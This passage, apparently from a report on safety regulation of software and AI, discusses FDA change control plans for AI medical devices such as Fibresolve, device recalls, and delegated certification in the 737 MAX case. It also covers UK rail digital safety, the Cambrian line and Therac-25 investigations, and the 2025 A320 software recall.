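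If the retrained model reaches the target in the planned tests, the maker can release it, update the instructions and record the change. Results on the new machines must be statistically equivalent to those on the old ones. But using the same images to train the model to detect collapsed lungs as well would require a new submission, even if the model detected them just as accurately, because the plan did not include that use.

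The maker must also follow the method in its plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains the software but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission.

The size of the test matters as much as the target, but a plan that specified only "90%" would accept that score from a test of any size. If the retrained X-ray model finds 90 of 100 misplaced tubes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the model may be no better than the original. If it finds 360 of 400, the interval is about 87% to 93%, which is good evidence of an improvement.

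The FDA's guidance also covers devices that update themselves without anyone reviewing each change, whereas EASA's proposal would forbid safety-related systems from learning in service. According to MedTech Dive, however, the AI devices on the market when the FDA issued the guidance in December 2024 were "locked", meaning their algorithms did not adapt in use.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition has to be.

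### A retrained lung-scan model

Imvaria's Fibresolve shows how a PCCP works in practice. It analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The result is either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive", and specialists consider it alongside other evidence. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024.

The FDA accepted a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for Imvaria's Fibresolve in November 2025 (FDA, 2025). The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung-function results. A new version must perform no worse than the old one by more than a set margin, a standard called non-inferiority.

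Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Imvaria, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. They added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined its output with the original network's. If any of this information is missing, the software uses the original network alone. They then ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

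| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients correctly flagged, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The two versions gave different results for ten patients. These figures imply that the update corrected eight mistakes and introduced two. Such small differences could be due to chance, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge, but the study only had to show that the update was less than ten percentage points worse. For the share of IPF patients flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed easily.

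A ten-point margin is wide for a model that detects only 41% of cases. With similar uncertainty, a version that detected four fewer IPF patients than the original could also have passed this part of the test. Imvaria's plan therefore requires each new version to meet the overall targets set for the original device as well.

Those targets matter more if Imvaria makes many updates. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker compares every retrained model with the original device, so small losses in performance cannot accumulate unnoticed. The public summary of Imvaria's plan instead calls for comparison with "the prior version". The two comparisons are the same for a first update, but after that only the fixed targets would limit a gradual decline. Congress dealt with a related problem in section 515C. If another company seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a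 PCCP, it must compare it with the version from before any changes under the plan.

The 300 patients were also a weak basis for the test. *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA's review of the original version, warned that their scans, taken between 2005 and 2018, might not represent those from modern equipment. The FDA also disagreed with the study's main targets, because each compared Fibresolve with a standard that favoured the software. The agency still found a "small probable benefit", but required a further study with modern scans after authorisation.

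Testing the update on the same patients rules out differences between patients as the cause of any difference between the versions' results. But it cannot resolve the FDA's doubts about modern scans. Repeated use would also weaken the test. If a developer tries several versions on the same 300 patients and releases the one with the best score, that version may suit those patients without being better for others.

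### Forty-three plans

Few AI-enabled devices have a PCCP so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Some makers may not have intended to change their models, and the final guidance appeared only in December 2024, near the end of the study's second year.

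Public documents listed the intended changes for 90% of the 43 devices' plans and described a modification protocol for 83%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72%, they gave at least some information on every part of the plan, including the impact assessment and the plan for notifying users.

A public summary can mention an element without giving enough detail for an outsider to judge it. The FDA recommends that these summaries include the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance each change must achieve and how users will learn of it, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Fibresolve's summary covers the changes and outlines the tests but gives no figure for "non-inferior". The ten-point margin appeared eight months later, in the paper by Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues. A hospital that bought Fibresolve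 in the meantime could not have learned from the summary how much worse a new version was allowed to be.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A study led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University looked at 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, in a total of 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function.

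The study suggests that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures, because most of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. That is plausible, but the recalled devices may have been typical in this respect, since most AI-enabled devices on the market entered through 510(k), which doesn't require such trials. The 43% may also be too high, because the study ended less than a year after some devices were authorised in early 2024, so the data could include only their early recalls. On the other hand, the study left out software corrections that makers did not label as recalls.

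*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the root causes recorded for 162 recalls among 878 AI-enabled devices cleared through 510(k). The table groups the paper's root-cause categories by whether the learned model could have been at fault.

| Recorded cause | Recalls | Could the model be at fault? |
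|---|---|---|
| Software design or a software change | 75 | Possibly |
| Still under investigation | 37 | Possibly |
| Design of the device | 13 | Possibly |
| Manufacturing, components, suppliers or labels | 32 | Very unlikely |
| Other | 5 | Unclear |

About a fifth of the recalls therefore probably had nothing to do with the model. Many AI-enabled devices are large machines with one learned function, and a scanner may be recalled for a bad component. For the rest, the records do not separate a learned model's mistakes from ordinary software faults. "Software design" could mean that a model missed tumours in a group of patients absent from its training data, or that a conventional program displayed one patient's results under another's name. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the public databases lack detail on software faults. Nobody can calculate from these figures how often learned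 models fail, or whether they fail more often than conventional programs.

Only seven of the 75 software recalls (9%) had a cause labelled as a change, compared with 79% in the FDA's earlier analysis of recalls from the 1990s, but this may not mean that changes have become much less dangerous. Locked models might explain part of the drop. A difference in how causes are recorded seems a simpler explanation, because only about 8% of software recalls for other 510(k) devices had such a label in Chen and colleagues' figures. The earlier analysis counted recalls in which a change had introduced the defect, whereas the newer records assign each recall to a cause category. If a programmer makes a design error while updating a product, the maker can record the cause as "software design", and the recall is then not counted as caused by a change.

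### The cost of waiting

Slow review of changes can also harm patients. The last Therac-25 overdose happened while the FDA and AECL were still discussing corrections. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without good PCCPs, review could delay improvements to AI-enabled surgical tools. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that improvements used to take years to reach patients and that PCCPs greatly shorten the wait. Their own update is weak evidence of the benefit, since it correctly flagged only three more of the 83 IPF patients.

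Whether faster approval helps depends on how good the updates are. Suppose a model examines scans that show 10,000 tumours a year and misses 20 in every 1,000. If an update would reduce this to 15 but has to wait six months for approval, the old version misses 25 tumours that the new one would have found. But a harmful update that raised the misses from 20 to 40 in every 1,000 would cause 100 extra misses if the maker took six months to notice.

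Releasing updates immediately would prevent more misses than it caused as long as fewer than one update in five was harmful, even if a six-month review would catch every harmful one. A PCCP should do better than this simple comparison suggests, because the maker still has to test each update against limits the FDA has accepted.

The FDA has denied a petition for an exemption from 510(k) review for AI software that helps radiologists detect disease. The exemption would also have sped up updates, but makers would no longer have needed the FDA to accept their limits and tests in advance.

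In the same example, noticing a harmful update after one month instead of six would reduce the extra misses from 100 to about 17. Immediate release would then be the better choice even if half of all updates were harmful. In its guidance, the FDA accordingly suggests that makers plan how to monitor a changed device and consider whether they could return it to an earlier version.

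## Who checks the evidence

When a maker updates a medical device under a predetermined change control plan, its own staff run the tests and decide whether the new version has passed. The FDA accepts the method in advance but may never look at the results. Other regulators also rely on delegated review, in which the manufacturer's staff or an outside assessor does the checking. Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf, British railways hire independent safety assessors, and private organisations in the EU assess higher-risk medical devices.

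### Seeing, recognising and reporting

Reviewers need access to the evidence, or they will never see the document that reveals a fault. They need the technical competence to recognise the fault when they read about it. They also need enough independence to report it when their employer or client would prefer them not to. Roughly,

chance of stopping a fault = chance of seeing the evidence × chance of recognising the fault × chance of reporting it and getting someone to act

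If each of the three chances is 90%, the review stops about 73% of faults. If reviewers see the relevant evidence only 20% of the time and the other two chances stay at 90%, it stops about 16%. Even reviewers who always recognized a fault and acted on it could not stop more than 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why hiring better experts may achieve little. The assessor on the Cambrian line knew enough to ask about the French software, but received no evidence about the part that later failed.

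### The case for delegation

The people who know most about a new aircraft are usually the ones designing it. If a regulator hired some of them, their knowledge would become outdated as designs changed. Delegating certification work gives aviation authorities expertise they could not maintain themselves, and JATR, the international team that reviewed the 737 MAX, describes delegation as common practice at most authorities. In the United States, the FAA can grant a company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it set up a unit whose members make certification decisions for the agency.

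Delegation also leaves the regulator more time for harder questions. An FAA engineer who confirms hundreds of routine test results has less time to examine a new flight-control function. When the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final checks on new aircraft in September 2025, it said the change would allow more FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends.

This argument is strong when a question has a clear answer that an auditor can check later, such as whether a seat fabric passed a fire test. It is weaker for judgments, such as how quickly a pilot will respond to a fault, because an auditor who finds the paperwork in order may still not know whether the judgment was sound.

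### Forty-five people at the FAA

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500. Twenty-four of the 45 were engineers, including six senior engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness. JATR also found that the FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

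These numbers matter more because the office's engineers had to decide everything the FAA had kept for itself as well as oversee Boeing's reviewers. Oversight alone can be done by sampling the reviewers' work, as ONR does with safety cases. At the start of the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, in which a manufacturer proposes how it will show that it meets the rules. It delegated more as the project continued, including safety documents related to MCAS that it had originally kept. JATR thought a staff shortage might explain why too few FAA specialists took part.

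JATR could not establish how anyone chose which items to present to the FAA's staff. Other authorities have published guidelines for this, typically based on how critical or new an item is and on past experience. Such guidelines might not have singled out MCAS, because Boeing did not consider it new and rated it no higher than major in normal flight. A regulator that relies on the manufacturer's description to decide what deserves attention has in effect delegated that decision to the manufacturer too.

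Boeing's authorised engineers formally acted for the FAA but otherwise worked for Boeing. FAA rules require a company to protect such staff from undue pressure, but JATR found signs of pressure, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities. The FAA had already demanded a correction after interviewing these engineers. Boeing's procedures also made it hard for them to consult the FAA. They had to try to resolve any difficulty inside Boeing's organisation first. They could contact the FAA directly only to better understand one of its methods of compliance, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation.

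The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) held that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved. On the 737 MAX, the FAA knew too little about the flight-control software MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. JATR believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

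That is plausible but hard to prove. Boeing's assumption about pilots was consistent with FAA guidance, so an FAA engineer who followed the guidance could have reached the same hazard rating. Independent reviewers can share a mistake, as backup computers can. More FAA specialists would have helped most if some had been willing to question the agency's own four-second assumption.

### A summary and the files behind it

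The FAA also lacked access to much of Boeing's reasoning. Boeing gave it a summary of the functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function could go wrong and how serious the effects would be. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal coordination sheets. The summary reached the FAA when the aircraft was about to begin official flight tests, too late for the agency to influence the design of MCAS.

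Boeing left other documents out of date or did not submit them. It did not revise its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. It treated its aircraft-level analysis of single and multiple failures as an internal document, although EASA had recommended that manufacturers submit such analyses. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the function.

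Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but JATR concluded that the agency's engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which signals MCAS used, how it was built or how far it could move the stabiliser. Having more engineers read the same documents would not have solved this problem.

The certification already involved many long documents, so sending the FAA every file would not have solved the problem either. The JATR recommended that the agency refuse to accept a function's description if it is scattered across several documents. A few pages explaining that MCAS could repeatedly move the stabiliser based on a single sensor's readings would have been more useful than another thousand pages of analysis.

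### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve the people a manufacturer newly selects to act for it on aircraft designs, and must assign them FAA advisers.
- Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may forbid them to contact the agency's staff.
- Supervisors at airliner manufacturers who interfere with their work face civil penalties.
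- The FAA may not delegate a finding that a critical feature of an airliner meets the rules until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human factors, except for routine tasks.

The last change addresses the MCAS problem most directly, because it would have required the FAA to examine Boeing's assumptions about pilots before letting Boeing approve the function. A feature counts as critical if its failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. MCAS should have qualified, since Boeing rated its failure as hazardous in part of the flight envelope. But the manufacturer usually proposes the rating, so a rating that underestimates the hazard could still keep the FAA from examining a feature.

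The law also authorised money for the FAA to hire technical experts, including software and human-factors specialists, and required an outside panel to review how airliner manufacturers use delegation. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation against authorised staff, but that some remained, for example in how the company set their pay and ranked them for furloughs. A ban on interference helps when a manager orders an engineer to sign, but it is harder to enforce when the manager gives the engineer a slightly smaller raise the following year.

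In 2024 the U.S. Congress renewed some provisions of the law and required annual training for authorised staff, according to FAA testimony. The reform was still unfinished in July 2025, when Elias and Tang (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, listed the FAA's response to the required certification changes among the matters Congress might examine.

Boeing meanwhile regained much of the authority it had lost. The FAA had stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. The agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025, partly restored its authority to issue certificates that September, and announced in July 2026 that it could resume issuing them for both types. An eight-month review had found consistent production quality and similar results whether Boeing or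 the FAA certified the aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

The comparison is good evidence about production, because Boeing's staff and the FAA's were doing the same job and their results were comparable, but it is not evidence about delegated design approval. Airways points out that an airworthiness certificate covers an individual new aircraft, not the design of the type. Every 737 MAX with the original MCAS could have passed a perfect inspection, because each matched the approved design. To test Boeing's judgment of designs, FAA specialists could independently repeat a sample of its hazard ratings.

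### A first strategy for digital safety

Regulators need technical competence even if they delegate most of the checking, because someone has to decide whether an assessor's answer is good enough. Britain's railways had used computerised signalling for decades when the Office of Rail and Road advertised in November 2025 for a consultant to help with its "new (and first)" digital safety strategy. Its *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) set a maximum price of £25,000, excluding VAT.

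The consultant had about ten weeks, from 19 January to the end of March 2026, to review recent software and cyber incidents on the railways, look for lessons from other critical infrastructure, and draft both the strategy and a more detailed chapter on digital risks. The subjects included AI in safety-critical uses and longer-term risks such as quantum computing. At £1,000 a day, the budget would pay for 25 days of one person's work.

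ORR wanted a strategy because poor design, incorrect data and insufficient testing had caused several near misses. It cited the Cambrian line incident and a power disturbance in August 2019 that activated safety systems and stranded 31 trains. It said such failures had not yet harmed anyone, but thought the risk was clearly growing.

The £25,000 bought outside help with one project, and ORR's own staff were to finish the strategy, so the sum is a poor guide to ORR's total spending on digital safety. ORR had already given its inspectors initial training in the subject and planned more for the first three months of 2026. Still, £25,000 is a small sum for a first attempt at so broad a subject. ORR employs just over 370 people, who also regulate the railways' finances and monitor England's main roads.

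Inspectors do not need to know how to write signalling software. An inspector on the Cambrian project would have needed to ask whether the signallers' display was independent, and then notice that the French review did not establish this. A short course can teach people to ask about independence, but recognising an evasive or mistaken answer usually takes experience with real systems.

In May 2026, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) promised to publish the strategy by the end of September (*Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail*, 2026). Its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) outlined the strategy in advance. Railway companies are to manage digital risks, including those of AI, within their existing safety management systems and in the same way as other risks. ORR also wants manufacturers to cooperate more closely with the companies that use their products. A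 separate review had found that few in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance, so ORR planned to update its guidance by the end of 2026.

Closer cooperation is useful because the company legally responsible for a system often knows less about it than the supplier does. In *Chief Inspector's review*, ORR's chief inspector, Hines, says some of the railway's most significant risks lie where operators, infrastructure managers and suppliers meet. He also complains that assurance too often shows that arrangements exist "on paper", with limited evidence that they work in practice. ORR can use a strategy to ask for better evidence, but it will still need staff who can judge whether it has received it.

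AI might ease the shortage of such people. ORR plans to report by the end of March 2027 on the use of AI in authorising new trains and infrastructure. Applicants could use it to generate evidence of compliance, assessment bodies to evaluate that evidence, and ORR to assess the application.

Each use could save time, but together they could weaken the independence of the checks. If an applicant's AI model misses an assumption in a long hazard analysis, and the assessor and ORR use similar models, theirs may miss it too, much as language models often choose the same wrong answer. ORR has built its asset management team an experimental tool that shows its working steps so that staff can check its sources. This helps staff find mistakes in what a tool reports, but to find what it left out, someone has to read at least some of the original documents.

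### Relying on the contractor

MTR, Hong Kong's rail operator, blamed its contractor, Thales, for the 2019 collision near Central station. It found that Thales had made three errors when it changed the software. Tsang's *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash that closed section of Tsuen Wan* reports that the regulator agreed but added that MTR should avoid "being overreliant on the contractor".

To follow this advice, an operator can demand evidence that doesn't depend on reading code, such as a simulated takeover with two trains on conflicting routes. It can't reread all the contractor's code, since it bought the system partly because it couldn't write one itself.

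MTR's independent assessor raised warnings, but MTR did not stop the tests with trains. Contracts can reduce this problem by stating in advance which of an assessor's objections stop the work until they are resolved.

### When the supplier can't see the data either

Thales could at least examine its own software, but a supplier that builds on a purchased AI model may have no access to the most important evidence about that model. Suppose a company that makes obstacle detectors for trains buys a general image-recognition model and trains it further on 50,000 pictures of railways. The vendor trained the original model on hundreds of millions of images and keeps them secret. When the operator asks what the model learned from, the supplier has to ask the vendor, which declines to answer.

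The secret images are in effect most of the detector's specification. An assessor can check the 50,000 railway pictures for bad labels and missing conditions, but nobody outside the vendor can check whether the secret images included many people lying down or almost none. The further training may or may not correct such a gap.

The secrecy also makes other evidence less reliable. If the supplier tests the detector on pictures from the internet, the vendor may have already trained the model on those pictures, which would make the score too high. If a second supplier built the backup detector on the same purchased model, both detectors may miss the same person. If the detector uses the model over a network, the vendor could replace the model without anyone on the railway deciding to change it.

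The supplier can deal with some of this without seeing the data. It can take new test pictures after the vendor has finished training, keep a fixed copy of the model's weights, and require the vendor to identify the model so that the operator can check whether a backup uses the same one.

An assessor can test a model without access to its training data. As with the lamps, 3,000 new and independent pictures without a miss support a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 under the same conditions, whoever trained the model. With access, the assessor would know which conditions to test. If the vendor had used hardly any pictures of people lying down, for example, the assessor could ask for 3,000 more of those. Without access, the assessor has to guess, and may think of fog and darkness but not of someone who has fallen onto the track.

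Safety engineers have long used purchased parts that they could not fully inspect, including microprocessors and operating systems. But a microprocessor comes with a specification of what each instruction should do, and millions of users may have exposed its common faults. A purchased image model has no comparable specification for recognising people on railway tracks, and a good record at sorting holiday photographs would be weak evidence that it could do that job.

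The EU's AI Act offers limited help. It generally requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them, and to publish a summary of the training content. An image model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. Even if it does, a summary that lists large collections of web images won't reveal how many show a person lying down.

A regulator could ask the vendor to let an independent assessor examine the data in confidence, which would protect trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the regulator can accept only those claims about the detector that new tests support, or require protection that works whatever the model outputs, such as a separate sensor that stops the train. Even an applicant that cannot see the training data must demonstrate safety in another way or accept a less critical use for the model.

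## Finding faults after approval

An assessor who can't see a model's training data may approve the model without knowing which conditions it handles badly. Faults in conventional software also get past reviewers, and regulators then depend on people finding them in service. Someone has to notice a failure and report it, investigators have to find the cause, and the regulator has to make sure the maker corrects every copy. Since a design fault is in every copy, one good report can protect everyone who uses the product, provided it isn't lost.

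### One injury at a time

AECL told hospitals that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the hospitals did not know of each other's cases. They had little reason to doubt AECL, because the machine's instruments showed a low dose when the beam was far too strong. According to Leveson and Turner, patients' reactions were the only real indication of how serious the problem was.

A hospital that saw one unexplained burn among thousands of treatments could reasonably look for another explanation, but anyone who knew of three such injuries on eleven machines within seven months had good reason to suspect the machine. AECL was best placed to connect the injuries. After the first accident, a physicist at the hospital in Marietta telephoned the company. Leveson and Turner think this call should have led to an extensive investigation, and that the first lawsuit should have prompted an immediate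 response.

AECL, the regulators and the machine's users first reviewed all six accidents together in March 1987, 21 months after the first one. The users asked for an audit trail, a printed record of what the program had done, to help them diagnose faults. AECL's quality assurance manager replied that the computer had too little memory to produce one. He also refused to give users the source code, so they had no way to investigate the software themselves.

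### Deleted evidence on the Cambrian line

When the Cambrian line lost its temporary speed limits in October 2017, three drivers passed without reporting anything. Railway rules required them to read the limits in a weekly notice and report any that were missing from their screens. But *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), an interim report by RAIB, points out that staff rely heavily on the signalling system's speed information, which may override what they remember from the notice. The missing limits were also easy to overlook because, according to the report, trains in many places were already slowing for a station or a permanent limit.

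After the fourth driver reported the problem, staff concentrated on getting the trains running again. A technician restarted the signalling computers several times and then called the supplier, Ansaldo STS. Its engineer advised deleting the contents of a database in GEST, the system that stored the limits. Normal service resumed at 15:50, less than six hours after the driver's report, but the database was gone and the system had overwritten GEST's event log. Nobody had told the staff what to save, and they kept one log but not the GEST records, which had never been useful before.

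Without those records, Ansaldo had to find the fault by experiment. So few design documents survived that its engineers had to work out from the code how their own company's program worked. They built a replica of the control centre's system in France, and in August 2018, ten months after the incident, they produced a matching failure. In its final report, in December 2019, RAIB called the corrupted database only the "probable" cause, because it could not rule out electrical interference, a power problem or a timing fault.

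An investigator with a physical fault can examine the broken part. With software there is nothing to look at, and most investigators can't test the code without the supplier's help. Brown (2021), in *Investigating Software Failures*, describes how RAIB, where he was an inspector, judged whether a suspected cause was the right one. The suspected failure had to:

- occur under the conditions recorded at the time
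- look to users as they had described it, in this case with all the limits still on the screen
- leave the same traces in the surviving logs.

Engineers could freeze part of the program in the laboratory to see what happened, but they also had to identify something that could have frozen it in service. Brown warns that finding one failure that fits the evidence doesn't exclude others. More failures will fit when fewer records survive.

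The railway industry had also made it hard to learn from earlier failures of this kind. In 2008 it introduced a standard form for reporting signalling failures, which sorted them by type so that analysts could look for patterns. The section for the Cambrian line's type of signalling was blank because nobody had enough experience to list the ways it could fail. It was still blank in the 2016 version, five years after the line's system entered full service. RAIB found no formal process at Network Rail for learning from the forms or sharing lessons between areas such as signalling and electrical control.

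RAIB recommended a procedure for preserving data on the line, which the regulator recorded as implemented in May 2021 (ORR, 2021). Its recommendation on learning from software failures across the railway was not marked closed until March 2024, more than six years after the incident (Stewart, 2024).

### Nineteen weeks between two crashes

After the Lion Air crash on 29 October 2018, the evidence soon pointed to MCAS. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to the aircraft's operators. It listed warnings that might accompany a faulty angle-of-attack sensor and told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* of 2020, the FAA had deleted the only mention of MCAS from the draft. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name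 could have confused crews in an emergency.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. It did not explain how MCAS used the sensors or require any training, and its long list of warnings did not help pilots recognise an MCAS failure. Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS to airlines, many of which had asked for information.

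In early December, the FAA estimated what would happen if Boeing never corrected MCAS and pilots had only the directive to help them. It assumed that:

- one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation
- the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, with a life of 30 years
- each crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the fleet would have more than 15 further crashes over its lifetime, about one every two years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA expected Boeing to have a correction by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, 19 weeks after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed.

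The FAA's figures help explain its decision. It estimated 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The much smaller fleet accumulated only about 115 aircraft-years between the two crashes. By this simplified calculation, the FAA's estimate implied about a 1% chance of another crash in that time.

The estimated risk was low almost entirely because the FAA assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes in those 19 weeks would rise from about 0.012 to 0.6, with a nearly even chance of at least one. By December 2018, two crews had faced the fault and one of them had crashed. The directive should have helped later crews, but the FAA had little basis for expecting 99 out of 100 to succeed.

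Boeing had evidence that might have changed the estimate. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. Boeing had also known since August 2017 that the warning that sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to postpone the correction until 2020. Boeing wrote a notice to airlines about the missing warning but never sent it.

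The committee's report harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but the risk estimate came from the FAA itself. The committee could not establish which of the agency's leaders had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details. He defended the decision to wait for the correction by saying that pilots are part of the system.

The FAA acted quickly, issuing its directive nine days after the crash, but it made the mistake of choosing a temporary remedy that depended on pilots. A crew had just failed to do what Boeing's safety assessment expected of them. A regulator that suspects an assumption contributed to an accident needs a remedy that works even if the assumption is wrong. For the 737 MAX, that probably meant grounding the aircraft, because there was no earlier, safer version of MCAS to restore.

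### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command. The autopilot corrected the descent after several seconds, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). Airbus analysed the event and announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls (Airbus, 2025).

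EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025), issued the same day, covered one version of the elevator aileron computer, which helps to control the aircraft's pitch and roll. In the worst case, a malfunction could move the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Once the directive took effect, just before midnight on 29 November, operators had to replace or modify the computer before the next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place to do the work.

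About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the modification (Airbus, 2025). Most could be fixed by reversing a recent software update, but some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). The FAA had issued a matching order on 28 November. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 American aircraft might need the work, at three hours of labour each.

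| | Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Crash that killed 189 people | Descent of a few seconds |
| Time from event to emergency directive | 9 days | 29 days |
| Main remedy in the directive | Pilots follow an existing procedure | Operators replace or modify the computer |
| Safer software | Expected about nine months after the crash | Already existed |
| Aircraft | 387 by March 2019 | About 6,000 |

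EASA acted before it was certain of the cause. It called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, used the same words. Acting on a suspicion was easier because the remedy was inexpensive and did not require a complete explanation. If the older software version was safe, operators could install it while engineers continued to investigate.

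This was partly luck. Airbus had an earlier version to return to, and a brief descent had revealed the fault before it caused a crash. The aircraft also kept flying with the suspect computers during the four weeks of analysis. Still, the case shows that a regulator can do a lot when a manufacturer investigates a minor event thoroughly and knows which version each aircraft has.

### When a mistake looks ordinary

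A crew can report an unexpected descent, but when a learned component overlooks a tumour, there is no comparable event to report. The hospital may find the tumour a year later, and since radiologists also miss tumours, the miss looks like ordinary misjudgement. If anyone investigates, they may blame the radiologist who agreed with the component. Even a developer who learns of the miss may see no fault to report, because the component's approved performance allows for some misses.

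A component can also get worse without anyone changing it. Hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and revise their procedures, so the images gradually become less like those used in training. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) calls this data drift and warns that it can reduce a device's performance or reliability. The failure may have no specific date, as was the case with Boeing's wrong assumptions about crews.

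As with the Therac-25, someone has to combine cases from different hospitals, because each hospital has too few to notice a moderate decline. Suppose a component normally misses 2% of tumours, and drift doubles this to 4%. A hospital with 100 tumours a year would average four misses instead of two, but even without drift it would see four or more about one year in seven. If 50 such hospitals combined their records, they would average 200 misses a year instead of 100, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

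Finding the cause is easier in one respect, because an investigator can usually reproduce the mistake in minutes if the hospital has kept the scan and the developer has kept the weights and settings, whereas Ansaldo needed ten months. But reproducing the mistake doesn't explain it, because there is no faulty line of code to find. The explanation may be that the training data contained too few scans from a certain type of scanner. An investigator can check this by testing the component on many more scans from that type, and a higher miss rate would support the explanation. If retraining with the missing scans removed the mistake, that would be weaker evidence, because retraining changes the component in other ways too.

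Regulators would also find it harder to correct every copy. Airbus could reverse an update, but that doesn't help when a component fails because something at the hospital has changed, such as its scanners. The previous version may do even worse on the new scanners. A regulator could tell hospitals to stop using the component with those scanners, but only if someone has identified them as the trigger. It might also have to look for similar failures in other products, as EASA did when its A320 directive invited reports from aircraft it did not cover. For learned components, the regulator would need to know which other products use the same underlying model.

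### AI in the adverse-event database

The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunctions in a public database called Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. It found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of them, a lower share than for other devices.

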